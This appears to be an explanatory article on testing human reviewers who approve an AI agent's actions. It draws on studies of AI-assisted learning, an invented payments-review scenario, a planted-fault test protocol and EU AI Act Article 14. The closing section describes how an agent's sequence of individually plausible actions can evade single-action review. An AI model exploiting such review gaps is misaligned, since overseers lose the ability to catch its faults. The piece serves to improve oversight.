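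Every programmer with the assistant finished the second task within the 35-minute limit, while four of those without it did not, giving the unassisted group a completion rate of 85 per cent. But the assisted group scored lower on the quiz, averaging 50 per cent compared with 67 for the other group, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the unassisted programmers had met more errors during the tasks and learned from fixing them.

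Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write everything and pasted in the result, and they averaged 39 per cent. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 per cent. This difference would be hard to see in the finished programs. But the groups were small and the programmers chose their own approach, so the two who asked questions may simply have been keener to learn.

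*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split on a larger scale. The randomised trial involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others with a version designed to protect learning. Performance during practice improved by 48 per cent with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent with the protective version, according to the abstract reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. After losing access to the chatbots, students who had used the ordinary one did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had either. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

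Both experiments show that assisted performance can rise while unaided knowledge falls, so an employer cannot use assisted performance to estimate unaided knowledge. Neither experiment measured oversight, however. The students were learning algebra, and Shen and Tamkin did not ask their programmers to approve anything.

Testing people without AI is also difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants used AI when the rules forbade it, despite explicit warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to verify that participants were working without AI.

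### Two hundred proposed actions

In an invented example, an AI agent handles a company's payments, and an employee must approve or reject each action it proposes. In one session she sees 200 proposed actions, 10 of them faulty. She rejects 8 of the faulty actions and 4 sound ones. A colleague approves every action.

| Score | Colleague who approves everything | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 190 of 200 (95%) | 194 of 200 (97%) |
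| Faulty actions rejected | 0 of 10 (0%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Sound actions wrongly rejected | 0 of 190 (0%) | 4 of 190 (2%) |
| Faulty actions rejected for the right reason | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

The two people's success rates differ by only two points, although the colleague catches no faults. If faults were rarer, at one in 1,000 actions, the colleague would score higher than the reviewer. The colleague would score 99.9 per cent, while the reviewer, with the same detection and false rejection rates as before, would average about 97.9 per cent.

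The last row comes from a debriefing, in which she identifies the real fault in only five of her eight correct rejections. Her rate of informed detection is therefore 50 per cent rather than 80. In one of the other three cases, the agent had proposed paying the same invoice twice, and she rejected the payment because she did not recognise the supplier, which is another example of inadvertent compliance. If the agent proves that the supplier is genuine and proposes the payment again, she will probably approve it.

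If a rejection ends the matter, 80 per cent is the better measure of how much protection she provides, because the payment is stopped whatever her reason. But her reason matters if the agent revises its work and tries again, as agents often do, or if the next duplicate invoice comes from a supplier she knows.

The three misinformed rejections probably weren't luck. She rejects only about 2 per cent of sound actions, so at that rate she would have rejected about 0.2 of the 10 faulty actions by chance. Some of the faulty actions probably looked unusual in ways unrelated to the fault. The researchers should find out whether real faults also look unusual, or whether they accidentally made the planted ones easier to notice.

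### A protocol for testing reviewers

A company or researcher could test reviewers like this:

1. Collect faults from incident reports and the agent's past work. For each one, write down what is wrong, which information on the reviewer's screen reveals it, which responses are acceptable and how much damage it could do.
2. Pair each faulty action with a sound one that looks similar. For the duplicate invoice, this could be a valid first payment to an equally unfamiliar supplier. A reviewer who rejects both is reacting to the supplier.
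3. Mix these actions into an ordinary workload, at the usual speed and in a copy of the system where approving a fault does no harm. Report the first fault separately, since reviewers may become suspicious after finding it.
4. Once the reviewer has made a decision and can no longer change it, ask "What led you to this decision?" Do so for every rejection and for a similar number of randomly chosen approvals.
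5. Debrief the reviewer the same day. Start with what he or she remembers, then show the action again and ask what would have happened if the company had carried it out.
6. Have two people who know the work judge separately whether each reason matches the written description of the fault.
7. Give the reviewer a few similar tasks to do without the agent.

In the fourth step, if only rejections require a reason, approving is quicker, and tired reviewers may choose it more often. Being asked for reasons may also make people more careful than usual. The techniques that Raees and Papangelis list as improving reliance include ones that make people think before accepting advice. A second group of reviewers who never give reasons would show how large the effect of asking is.

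A reason the reviewer records when making the decision should count for more than one given in the debriefing, because people can work out their reasons afterwards or misremember them. The judges should also note whether the reviewer gave a later explanation before or after seeing the action again. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also focuses on how people locate and define errors, in this case errors made by agents that operate a computer.

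The report on the test should give at least four separate figures: faults rejected, sound actions wrongly rejected, faults rejected for the right reason, and results on the unaided tasks. Combining them into one score would hide the problem again, because approving most of the sound actions could make up for missed faults. Reviewers' confidence when they missed a fault is also worth reporting. An unsure reviewer can ask a colleague for help, but most participants in the coding study who missed a defect saw no need to.

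Ten faults are too few to certify an individual reviewer. By Wilson's method, detecting eight out of 10 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 49 to 94 per cent, and detecting five gives 24 to 76 per cent. With 10 reviewers and 100 faults in total, an 80 per cent detection rate would have an interval of roughly 71 to 87 per cent. This interval is slightly too narrow because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

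### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Under Article 14 of the Act, a company that supplies such a system must enable its overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and detect anomalies. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

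Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the chapter containing the oversight rules. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

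The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, does not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the Commission to limit how the article applies to some products if other EU law gives equal protection. It also rewrites a separate duty to support "AI literacy" among staff, so that companies need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but does not prescribe an exam.

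Article 14 gives no method for testing whether an overseer understands the system, and there seems to be no common European one. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's recent draft guidelines cover transparency and which systems count as high-risk. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, but such national guidance does not bind companies across the EU.

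The coding study suggests that telling overseers about a system's limits is not enough to meet the requirement. All the participants had heard that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, yet one explained afterwards that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." A company that wants evidence of effective oversight would have to plant some faults and see who finds them.

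### How far the aviation comparison holds

Airline pilots hold licences and train on a particular aircraft, so if a pilot cannot say what the autothrottle does below 64 knots, a researcher knows that the pilot has forgotten or never learned something relevant to the job. Reviewers of AI systems have no shared syllabus, so the same failure can have more causes. A reviewer who misses the refund defect may trust the agent too much or may be a weak programmer. The protocol includes unaided tasks to help separate these causes. A reviewer who fails those tasks needs to learn the work itself, and advice about automation bias won't help much.

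The questions Sarter and Woods asked also had correct answers, because engineers had specified how the automation should behave. For many AI systems, nobody can fully explain a particular output, so asking a reviewer "Why did the agent do that?" would often test her ability to tell a plausible story. If researchers plant a fault instead, they know what is wrong with the action even if they can't explain why an agent would propose it.

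The standard of predicting, recognising failure and intervening in time can still apply after this change, but overseers have to predict how often things happen. A good reviewer might know that the agent rarely misreads an amount but often overlooks an earlier payment. Researchers could ask her to estimate the error rate for each kind of action and compare her estimates with the records.

AI systems also change faster than aircraft. Small differences between software versions confused some 737-300 pilots, and an AI developer may replace a model within months. The new version may make fewer errors but different ones, so a reviewer's habits and the faults planted to test the reviewer can become outdated. Researchers should record which version they tested and repeat at least part of the test after a major update.

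Someone who reviews 200 actions a day from an agent that makes one error in 1,000 will encounter a real fault about once a week. Faults were 50 times as frequent in the session in the invented example, which probably makes reviewers look better at catching them than they are. In the workshop study *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the organisers told participants that companies use only very accurate systems, which makes errors hard to detect.

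In the coding study, participants' attention may have faded after a single correct task. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the true effect could be much smaller. But if one success can make a reviewer even slightly less attentive, several hundred in a row are a serious concern.

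Researchers can plant faults in the real work of people who oversee AI, which they cannot do on a passenger flight. A company can, for example, slip a harmless fake payment into the daily queue and block it if the reviewer approves it. If one action in 1,000 is a planted fault, a reviewer who checks 200 actions a day would need 50 working days to see 10 of them. This is slow, but it measures ordinary attention, which a one-hour simulator session cannot. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies a weakness in this research that planted faults would also help address: most of the controlled studies use artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI at work.

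Agents can also fail in ways that a review of single actions will miss. Engineers can list an airliner's modes, even though the modes combine in many ways, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the action sequences and failures of an agent built for flexible use. Suppose the payment agent changes a supplier's bank details on Monday, raises its payment limit on Tuesday and pays a large invoice on Wednesday. Each action might look reasonable on its own. A test should include some faults of this kind, and if nearly everyone misses them, the company may need to change what reviewers see before it blames the reviewers.
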